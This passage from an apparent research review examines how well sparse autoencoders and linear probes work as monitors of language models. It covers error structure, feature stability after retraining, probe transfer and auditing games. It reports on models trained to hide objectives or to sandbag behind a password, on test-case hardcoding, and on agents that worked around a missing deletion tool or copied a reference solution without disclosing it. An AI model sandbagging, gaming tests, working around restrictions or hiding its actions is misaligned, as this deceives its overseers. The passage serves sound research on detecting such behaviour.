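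A model's output may also depend little on what a monitor reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model followed instructions to answer factual questions falsely. Removing the 16 SAE features most aligned with the probe shifted its score by 16% but changed the model's answer on only 6% of statements. Removing another 16 features, which ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer, shifted the score by 5% and changed 12% of answers. A test of the model's output could therefore miss damage to the information the probe reads.

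Comparisons between SAEs support this distinction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B. Unexplained variance was almost uncorrelated with two measures of how badly the features' separate effects predict their combined effect on behaviour (rank correlations of −0.11 to 0.03). Kantamneni and Engels likewise warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined a standard set of SAE tests and found that the most reliable was a version of sparse probing, which trains classifiers on a few features. Even that test was poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

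### The structure of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE error is far from random. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error, which predicted 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear function of the activation also predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. These SAEs thus consistently lost much of the same linear structure.

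The part that the map could not predict, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as SAEs grew wider at the same sparsity. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the 2025 journal version of the paper fits the unexplained variance with the curve

0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317),

where W is the number of features. The curve gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Adding the predicted error back to the reconstruction leaves about 12% unexplained at any width. The values for still wider SAEs are extrapolations.

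Wider and narrower SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens. Replacing the encoder with a pursuit algorithm reduced the total error slightly but barely changed the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues tested the linear and nonlinear parts separately, each raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

Later work suggests that some of the predictable error comes from unsuitable training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller and less linearly predictable error than the general Gemma Scope SAEs. A general SAE may have had no features left for the linear structure specific to clinical text.

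### Massive activations

Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text, where activations are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. In many models, the first token also has a massive activation, with a few coordinates far larger than usual. Early MLPs write these large values, which create attention sinks, tokens that receive attention largely regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of the models they studied, massive activations put about 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

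This can make variance explained almost meaningless. If PC1 carries a share s of the variance, then

total unexplained share = s × (unexplained share of PC1) + (1 − s) × (unexplained share of the rest).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, s, is 99.888%. The SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly but misses 33% of the remaining variance. That leaves only about 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004 of the total unexplained, so the SAE still explains 99.96% of the variance.

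Delisle and Tan also trained probes on raw activations to classify sentiment, emotion and news topics. For Qwen, average accuracy was 86.2% with the full activation, 86.3% without PC1, and 38.7% with PC1 alone, which is close to guessing. Removing PC1 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models they probed. So in Qwen, the roughly 0.1% of variance outside PC1 contained essentially all the evidence for these tasks.

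Massive activations also waste features. If PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the activation is (6, 0), an SAE can reconstruct it with one atom, 6(1, 0), or with two tilted atoms, 5(0.6, 0.8) + 5(0.6, −0.8). A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but not their size, so it doesn't favour the first solution if both fit within the limit. The tilted features are misleading when read one at a time. Removing the first leaves (3, −4), which has a large second coordinate where the original activation had zero. A penalty on the sum of the feature values favours the single atom, because its sum is 6 and the pair's is 10.

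On massive tokens in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least partly aligned with PC1. These tokens made up only 1% to 3% of the text, but a monitor that relied on them would have almost no features left for anything other than PC1.

To remedy this, the builder can subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% and the rise in prediction loss by 44%. In the other models, that error fell by only 1% to 5%.

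The bypass improved probe accuracy only slightly. For Qwen, a classifier on 20 selected features averaged 78.9% accuracy with the standard SAE and 79.3% with the bypass. Using 100 features raised these figures to 82.0% and 82.9%, so the small number of features probably limited accuracy more than the error that the bypass removed.

Not every published SAE has this problem. In the original Gemma Scope, the unexplained share outside PC1 is typically 2% to 5% higher than the total unexplained share, so massive activations probably had little effect on Engels and colleagues' results for Gemma. In Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total. In Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, it is about 99 times the total, but excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations makes the two shares nearly equal.

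### What a certificate guarantees

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace a model's activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and use the result to derive an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss. If the bound is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability, they count the SAE as preserving enough of the model's predictive behaviour.

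The bound adds four quantities. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with about 5,000 test sequences, these are:

- 6.21 bits for the measured loss with the reconstruction;
- 0.92 bits for the average difference between this loss and the original model's loss;
- 0.05 bits for tokens that need features absent from a separate calibration sample;
- 1.06 bits for sampling error.

The total is 8.24 bits, compared with 5.30 for the original model's measured loss and 16.97 for uniform guessing. The guarantee holds only if the test sequences are drawn independently from the same distribution as future text. It applies to a smoothed loss, which averages the model's predictions with uniform guessing to limit the loss on any single token.

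The table shows how the results vary by layer. The limit is the value that the bound approaches as the test sample grows.

| Layer | Same top prediction as the original model | Loss with the reconstruction (bits) | Limit of the bound (bits) | Below uniform guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 | 26.29 | Never |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.7 | 17.05 | Never |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.7 | 12.52 | Yes |
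| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 | 7.17 | Yes |

No amount of test data would be enough to certify layers 4, 8, 12 or 16. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest feature values at each token, regardless of the rule used to train the SAE, which may have contributed to the poor results. Layer 20 passes, although the substituted model's top prediction differs from the original's almost two-thirds of the time. The standard, uniform guessing, is very low, and the guarantee covers average loss, not deception or misuse.

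A builder can apply the same kind of statistics directly to a monitor. If the monitor catches 90% of 1,000 independently sampled attacks, the allowance for sampling error is √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039, so its recall on such attacks is at least 86% with 95% confidence. This bound again depends on the sampling assumption, which is weak because attackers deliberately change their methods.

### Locating the missing evidence

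A more useful test for a monitor is to fit the same kind of probe three times, on the activation, the reconstruction and the error. All three fits should use the same labels, tokens and pooling, but the ridge penalty should be chosen separately for each, because error vectors are usually shorter and a probe on them would otherwise incur a larger penalty for the same scores. The comparison should use recall at the monitor's false-positive rate.

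| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | The SAE kept the evidence |
| Works | Works | Works | Both parts contain evidence |
| Works | Fails | Works | The reconstruction lost the evidence |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The probe needs both parts together |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The layer or the training examples are unsuitable |

If a probe on the reconstruction works but a probe on the SAE features does not, the builder should check how the second probe selects and pools features. The reverse can also happen, because different codes can have the same reconstruction. With the three atoms a, b and c from the first section, the codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both give (1.2, 1.6), so only a probe on the features can tell them apart. If a probe on the reconstruction fails, the builder should also test the features before attributing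 the failure to the SAE.

The test set should include new kinds of attack, because those were where the reconstruction probes of Smith and colleagues fell short.

### Recovering it

A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but the error falls slowly as width increases. On Engels and colleagues' curve, using 64 times as many features removes less than a third of the error. Allowing more active features per token reduces the nonlinear part of the error as well, but makes the code less sparse.

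More suitable training data can improve an SAE without widening its dictionary, as with the clinical SAEs and the specialised image dictionaries. Safety data are usually too scarce to train an SAE from scratch, so *SAFER* (2025) trains one on general text and then fine-tunes it on a small safety dataset. The SAE is applied to a reward model, which scores other models' replies. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend fine-tuning a general SAE on some chat data, although this only partly closed the gap to the probe on raw activations. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, possibly because the objective was still squared error.

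Deshpande instead adds a penalty to the training loss when ridge probes make different predictions from the reconstruction than from the original activation. In three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, this reduced the differences by 10.6% to 11.4%, with almost the same reconstruction error and sparsity. The penalty can also prioritize chosen tasks. On artificial data, this reduced the differences on new tasks of the prioritized kind by 25%. A builder could try prioritizing deception labels this way. However, on a Pythia model, the general version did not improve probes limited to a few features, the kind of probe people can most easily interpret.

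The surest remedy is to give the monitor the error as well as the features. A linear probe can then reproduce any raw probe with weights w by putting weight w·dᵢ on feature i and w on the error, with a suitable offset. This restores the lost accuracy, but the raw probe is just as accurate and takes much less compute. Keeping both parts does let an overseer see how much of an alarm's score comes from the features. If the features contribute 0.6 to a score of 3 and the error contributes 2.4, a description based on the features accounts for only a fifth of the score.

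Engels and colleagues suggest passing a few dense directions around the SAE, as the bypass does with PC1. Adding the PC1 value to 20 bypass features did not improve Qwen's probe accuracy, which is expected because PC1 contains so little evidence for those tasks. A builder could instead pass the direction of a trained deception probe around the SAE and train the SAE on the remainder. The monitor would then keep the evidence that the probe uses, but it could still miss behaviours that nobody has labelled.

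## What changes when a dictionary is retrained

The features that a monitor reads come from one training run. If the builder retrains the SAE, to add data or because the model has changed, some of those features may have no close counterpart in the new dictionary. This differs from the instability of learned MRI reconstruction, which is a sensitivity to small changes in the input.

### Why two runs differ

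An SAE's training loss is non-convex, so gradient descent can end in different minima depending on where it starts. K-SVD's result can also depend on its starting point, but Elad and Aharon began its training from cosine atoms, so every run started from the same place. SAE training usually starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed.

Two different dictionaries can be equally good minima of the training loss. Suppose a concept such as the time of day takes up a plane, and activations are equally likely to point in any direction within it. One SAE has atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If each activation can use two features, both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. But an activation of length 1 at 0 degrees activates one feature in the first SAE and two in the second, at 60 and 300 degrees, each with a value of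 1. Averaged over all directions, the two dictionaries have the same error and sparsity, so their loss is the same.

A larger dictionary can divide the same activations in more ways. In feature splitting, several specific features in a large SAE replace a single general feature in a smaller SAE. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with L may stay at zero on "lion" because the SAE also has a feature for that word.

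Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose the activation at "lion" is g + s, where g stands for the initial L and s for the animal. Representing it with separate atoms for g and s takes two active features, while a single atom along g + s takes only one and lets the initial-L feature stay at zero. A general deception feature could likewise stay at zero on a kind of deception that has its own feature.

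The research group EleutherAI suggested that training runs produce different dictionaries because they absorb different concepts while reaching similar losses. Later experiments by two of its researchers made absorption look unlikely as the main cause, because longer training increases absorption but made their runs agree more.

### How many features recur

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the seed changed. An SAE's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs one to one, maximising the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were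 at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another run responded to fragments of words.

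Runs agreed more when the dictionary was smaller, when fewer features were active at once, and when training lasted longer. They also agreed more for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. The 2026 conference version suggests that TopK runs may agree less because a TopK SAE's output jumps when one feature displaces another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also finds less agreement between runs with larger dictionaries. In its SAEs for Gemini, the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active features.

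In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. A feature counted as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions did not have to match.

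The table compares several kinds of SAE on that layer. Stable features recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable ones in at most 5%. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
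| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, more stable SAEs had worse reconstruction. The ReLU SAE left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, about 1.5 times as much as TopK. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### More data improves features after performance has levelled off

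Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 million activations, the SAEs' reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million. The best single feature for identifying a given concept was about as accurate for every amount of training data.

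The features themselves took much longer to match. For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion and, in brackets, the share that merely had the same partner in both pairings.

| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% (67%) | 28% (76%) |
| 25 million | 17% (80%) | 41% (83%) |
| 50 million | 29% (83%) | 47% (85%) |

If a builder stops training when reconstruction levels off, the dictionary's features may therefore still change with more data. It is unclear how far they would eventually converge, because the comparison lacks a second full-data run with a different seed. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same feature number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

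Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of two SAEs converge as data increase if four conditions hold. The runs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the same distribution, training must approach the best possible loss, and only one dictionary can achieve that loss, ignoring the order of its features. More data cannot make the last condition true, and it fails for the time-of-day plane, where two different dictionaries are equally good.

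### What a monitor would lose

Suppose a monitor uses 20 labelled features, each with a 30% chance of recurring when the dictionary is retrained. On average, 6 would recur. If the features recur independently, the number would be between 4 and 8 about 78% of the time. At the 75% average rate that Gerasimov and colleagues found, an average of 15 would recur.

Surviving features would have new numbers and might need new thresholds. Suppose an activation of length 3 lies along the old atom, and the alarm threshold is 2.5. If the new atom has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the old one, its inner product with the activation is only 2.1, so a monitor that compares this inner product with the old threshold would miss the case.

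These averages cover all features, but someone building a monitor picks the ones that best separate bad cases from harmless ones. Those features may be stronger and more stable than most. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Deleting stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting unstable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

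Deception is a harder case because it is presumably rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially. A deception feature could have a clear meaning and still be rare. Frequency also doesn't reliably predict stability. Paulo and Belrose found that many features with no match in other runs were active more often than features found in every run.

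A behaviour may still be detectable after retraining loses some features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs largely span the same subspace, although few individual directions recur. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true features pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 shared a plane. The 80 recurred in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

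In the time-of-day example, neither SAE has any reconstruction error, so a classifier that combines all the features can give the same scores after retraining if its weights are changed, even though none of the original features remains. Any explanation that refers to individual features must also change. A monitor that uses only one feature may not be able to give the same scores, but Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that the builder could often use the original labelled examples to find an equally accurate replacement.

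### Making runs agree

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to stabilise dictionaries for image models. With ordinary TopK SAEs, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their method requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights. A relaxed version lets atoms move a limited distance from such averages. Fel and colleagues report that stability improved greatly and that the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as the best SAEs.

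Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the stability to a simpler cause, the starting dictionary. Every archetypal run started from the same dictionary of cluster centres in the data, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random dictionaries. They also started an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centres and compared all three versions on Pythia 160M. In the table, the distance between runs is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched atoms.

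| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start stabilised the ordinary SAE more than the archetypal one, with much less loss of reconstruction quality. When Brzozowski and Chung started archetypal runs from different dictionaries, the runs converged more slowly than ordinary ones. However, the experiments used few settings, and the archetypal constraint reduced reconstruction quality much less on images (54.2% of variance explained, compared with 57.3% without it).

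Brzozowski and Chung distinguish agreement at the end of training from convergence between runs that began far apart. Only convergence is evidence that the data determine the features. A monitor's builder may still want agreement for practical reasons, because starting the new SAE from the old dictionary, much as K-SVD's users started from cosines, could keep more labels usable. But agreement that comes from a shared starting point can be mistaken for a discovery. One study used Gemma Scope SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same seed.

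*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, instead ties the encoder to the decoder by requiring the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal one. With this constraint, runs with different seeds agreed more, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, and Brzozowski and Chung report that reconstruction also improved. If this holds more widely, dictionaries can be made more stable without worsening reconstruction.

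Another approach combines several runs. An ensemble can keep every feature from every run, but a monitor that uses all of them must run every encoder. At the earlier estimate of 2.2% of the model's computation per encoder, eight encoders would take about 18%. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 most likely to recur. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. It needs only one encoder, but the builder still has to train all the original SAEs. Selecting for recurrence could also discard rare features that a safety monitor needs.

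Some researchers question whether a single correct dictionary exists. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument that a multidimensional concept can have several valid sets of atoms, as in the time-of-day plane. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. On this view, two runs can produce different dictionaries without either being wrong.

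This is a good defence of a monitor that performs equally well with either dictionary, but it doesn't help a builder whose labels and thresholds apply to only one of them. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. To check consistency, EleutherAI computed an exact matching between two dictionaries with 131,072 features, which took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour requires much less computation and gave Gerasimov and colleagues almost the same matches as the exact method.

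### A new seed, a fine-tuned model and a new base model

The work needed after a change depends on whether the model's activations have changed as well as the dictionary.

| Change | Monitor on a dictionary | Linear probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, same model | Choose and label features again; reset thresholds | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned model | Check the old SAE and retrain it if necessary; choose features again, check labels and reset thresholds | Test on stored examples; refit if necessary and reset the threshold |
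| New base model | Train or convert an SAE; choose and label features and set thresholds | Run stored examples through the new model; choose a layer, refit and set the threshold |

A new seed is the easiest change to avoid, because the builder can keep using the old SAE while the model stays the same. A raw probe doesn't depend on the SAE. Refitting it on the same examples also gives the same probe, since ridge-penalised logistic regression has a convex loss with a single minimum.

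After fine-tuning, an old SAE often still reconstructs activations fairly well. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to chat, and by another 2–3% when the model changed too. However, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites an earlier experiment in which transfer worked for Mistral 7B but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B.

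Even when an SAE still works after retraining, the features selected from it may need to change. Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that most distinguished harmful from harmless instructions, separately for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Only 5 features appeared on both lists. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the base model had no chat template. But the chat model's list was also much better for controlling refusals. Removing the refusal direction with the chat model's list cut the safety score on harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while the base model's list cut it only to about 0.7. A builder who kept the old SAE and the old list could therefore miss most of the relevant features.

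Raw probes often transfer without refitting. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for truth probes on Mistral 7B. When tested on the chat model with four sets of statements, the base model's probe was at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the chat model's own probe, and on two sets it was more accurate.

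A simple calculation shows why rotation does so little harm. If the two classes form equal round Gaussian clouds, rotating the direction between them by 30 degrees preserves cos 30° ≈ 87% of the separation along the old probe's direction, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation on the reasoning models, more than expected from the angles.

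The threshold was less reliable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A builder who checked only AUROC after the update would have missed this rise in false alarms.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model can make old probes unreliable, and that fine-tuning for privacy does the most damage to probes for personal data. Refitting the probes on the updated model recovers most of the lost performance, so the information usually remains but lies in a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports losses after fine-tuning on refusals, but no comparable drop from storing the model at lower numerical precision. It instead describes each activation by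 its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples, and this method lost less performance.

A new base model generally makes the old atoms and probe weights useless. *Features of SAEs are universal* tests nine copies of Pythia 70M that differ only in the language model's random seed. One copy's SAE failed badly when applied directly to another, although the post argues that the copies' features match after an unknown rotation. A builder can estimate a conversion between two models' activations by running both models on the same text. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* uses affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add an offset, to transfer SAEs and probes even between models of different sizes. Starting from a converted SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

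Refitting a probe still takes far less compute. If the builder has stored 10,000 labelled conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the new model has to process 10 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAE in the earlier estimate. The builder must store the text because activations from the old model can't be used to fit a probe to the new one. For deception, the stored text may not be enough, because it contains lies that the old model told, and the new model may represent those differently from its own. Both kinds of monitor may therefore need labelled replies from the new model.

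## Finding unexpected behaviour and explaining alarms

Refitting a probe is quick when labelled examples exist, but nobody can label a behaviour they haven't thought of. An SAE trains without labels, so some of its features may respond to behaviours its builders never listed, and someone inspecting the active features could notice such a behaviour. This is the strongest argument for a learned dictionary, and it holds even though SAE probes are usually no more accurate than raw probes.

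### Concepts nobody named in advance

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the mixed record of SAEs by whether a concept is an input or an output of the task. In detection and steering, the concept is an input, because someone first decides to look for mentions of dogs or to make a model less sycophantic. SAEs have done poorly on these tasks and better on those where the concept is the answer, as in "What do popular headlines have in common?" An unknown concept can be a familiar idea, such as surprise, if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered.

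In their main example, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text), selected the features that best predicted how much engagement a headline gets, and had a language model describe those features. Each description became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and raters found them more helpful. It also beat selecting embedding coordinates directly, which compares a learned basis with a fixed one. Embedding coordinates may be a weak baseline, though, as MLP output coordinates were in the research on circuits.

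Discovery can tolerate unreliable features better than monitoring can. If a feature for questions misses a third of the headlines that contain a question, researchers can still label every headline separately and use those labels to test the hypothesis they drew from the feature. A monitor that relies on the same feature would miss a third of its cases.

That argument is weaker for a model's internal states. Anyone can check whether a headline contains a question, but the text of a conversation may not reveal whether the model is treating it as a test. Researchers then have to compare several internal readings, or change the activations and observe the effect. In one success that Peng and colleagues describe, a feature for "rabbit" was active as soon as a model finished the first line of a rhyming couplet. This suggested that the model had already planned the end of the second line, and intervention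 experiments confirmed it.

Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts. Developers already know they want to detect deception and assistance with weapons, so a dictionary must find concepts missing from their lists to be worth using.

### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and three of four teams found the objective. That result alone doesn't show which tools helped them.

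In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling them, and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. Each time, it chatted with the model, used the tool, and ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

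The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. If each prompt has 20 tokens, that makes 50,000 readings, so the tool discarded tokens whose features had no common theme.

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of them read activations. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

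They did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The table shows how often the agent found this bias in one of these models.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle, which describes activations in words | 14 |
| Varied openings for the model's reply | 15 |
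| Varied texts for the model to continue | 15 |

The SAE listed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. If the tool made no difference and the nine successes fell at random among the 32 runs, the chat-only agent would get at most one of them about 0.8% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from 56 models, so luck could have contributed, but the features' subject matches the hidden behaviour. Peng and colleagues describe this kind of discovery, although three other tools made it more reliably than the SAE.

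A relevant feature was not always enough for the agent to find the behaviour. One model hardcoded test cases, writing programs that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Generic prompts may also leave the important features inactive. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the activation-based tools revealed this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. An SAE isn't limited by labels, but someone still has to choose the conversations it is applied to.

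These results depend partly on the agent, Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of raw tools.

### A game with innocent models

An auditor must also avoid accusing harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, which means hiding capabilities during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

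The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to investigate the five models without training them. It classified only one correctly, accusing all three benign models and missing Cedar. Deception probes gave Cedar high scores, but the team didn't trust the probes, partly because double negatives also triggered them. In another 80 hours, with training allowed, the team identified Cedar but still classified only two models correctly.

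The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, which the red team had fine-tuned from that model. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. Features like these appeared more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, where more of the top features concerned step-by-step reasoning.

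One feature, for the assistant acknowledging that it may be wrong, seemed especially promising because its activity rose more from ordinary chat to tests in Cedar than in the same model unlocked with the password. But Cedar's values on ordinary chat were unusually low, by 1.01 units, and its uncorrected values on the tests were no higher than the unlocked model's. The blue team also could not have made this comparison, because it had neither the password nor the original model.

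More troublingly, the original Llama, which was benign, also had a suspicious feature. Its most active feature on the tests had a label about explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although its answers contained no explicit refusals. An auditor who saw this in an unknown model could easily have concluded that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. Their doubts seem justified, because they already knew which models were sandbagging when they found the suspicious features, and the benign model had one too.

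### Features in system cards

Anthropic's system cards describe SAEs in use. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with SAE features as a practical tool for investigating the model's behaviour. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the first large-scale use of white-box monitoring on its training transcripts.

The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and evaluation awareness, and used pairs of contrasting examples to find matching features. The search therefore began mostly with known concepts, though the researchers also added features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

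They periodically sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This rule flags many transcripts because false alarms add up over features, as they do over repeated checks. With 50 independent features, about 40% of transcripts would get at least one flag. Claude therefore grouped the flagged transcripts, removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and picked out the concerning ones for people to review.

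In one transcript, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model emptied some files. The task required deleting them, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding this workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The feature could lead reviewers to the problem even if the list of concepts did not include missing tools.

Probes for known concepts can also reveal unexpected behaviour. In June, Anthropic ran trained probes on every transcript during most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a coding agent that had copied from a reference solution in the project's history without telling the user. Finding a behaviour without labels for it therefore doesn't always require an SAE, because a varied set of probes can detect things they weren't built to detect.

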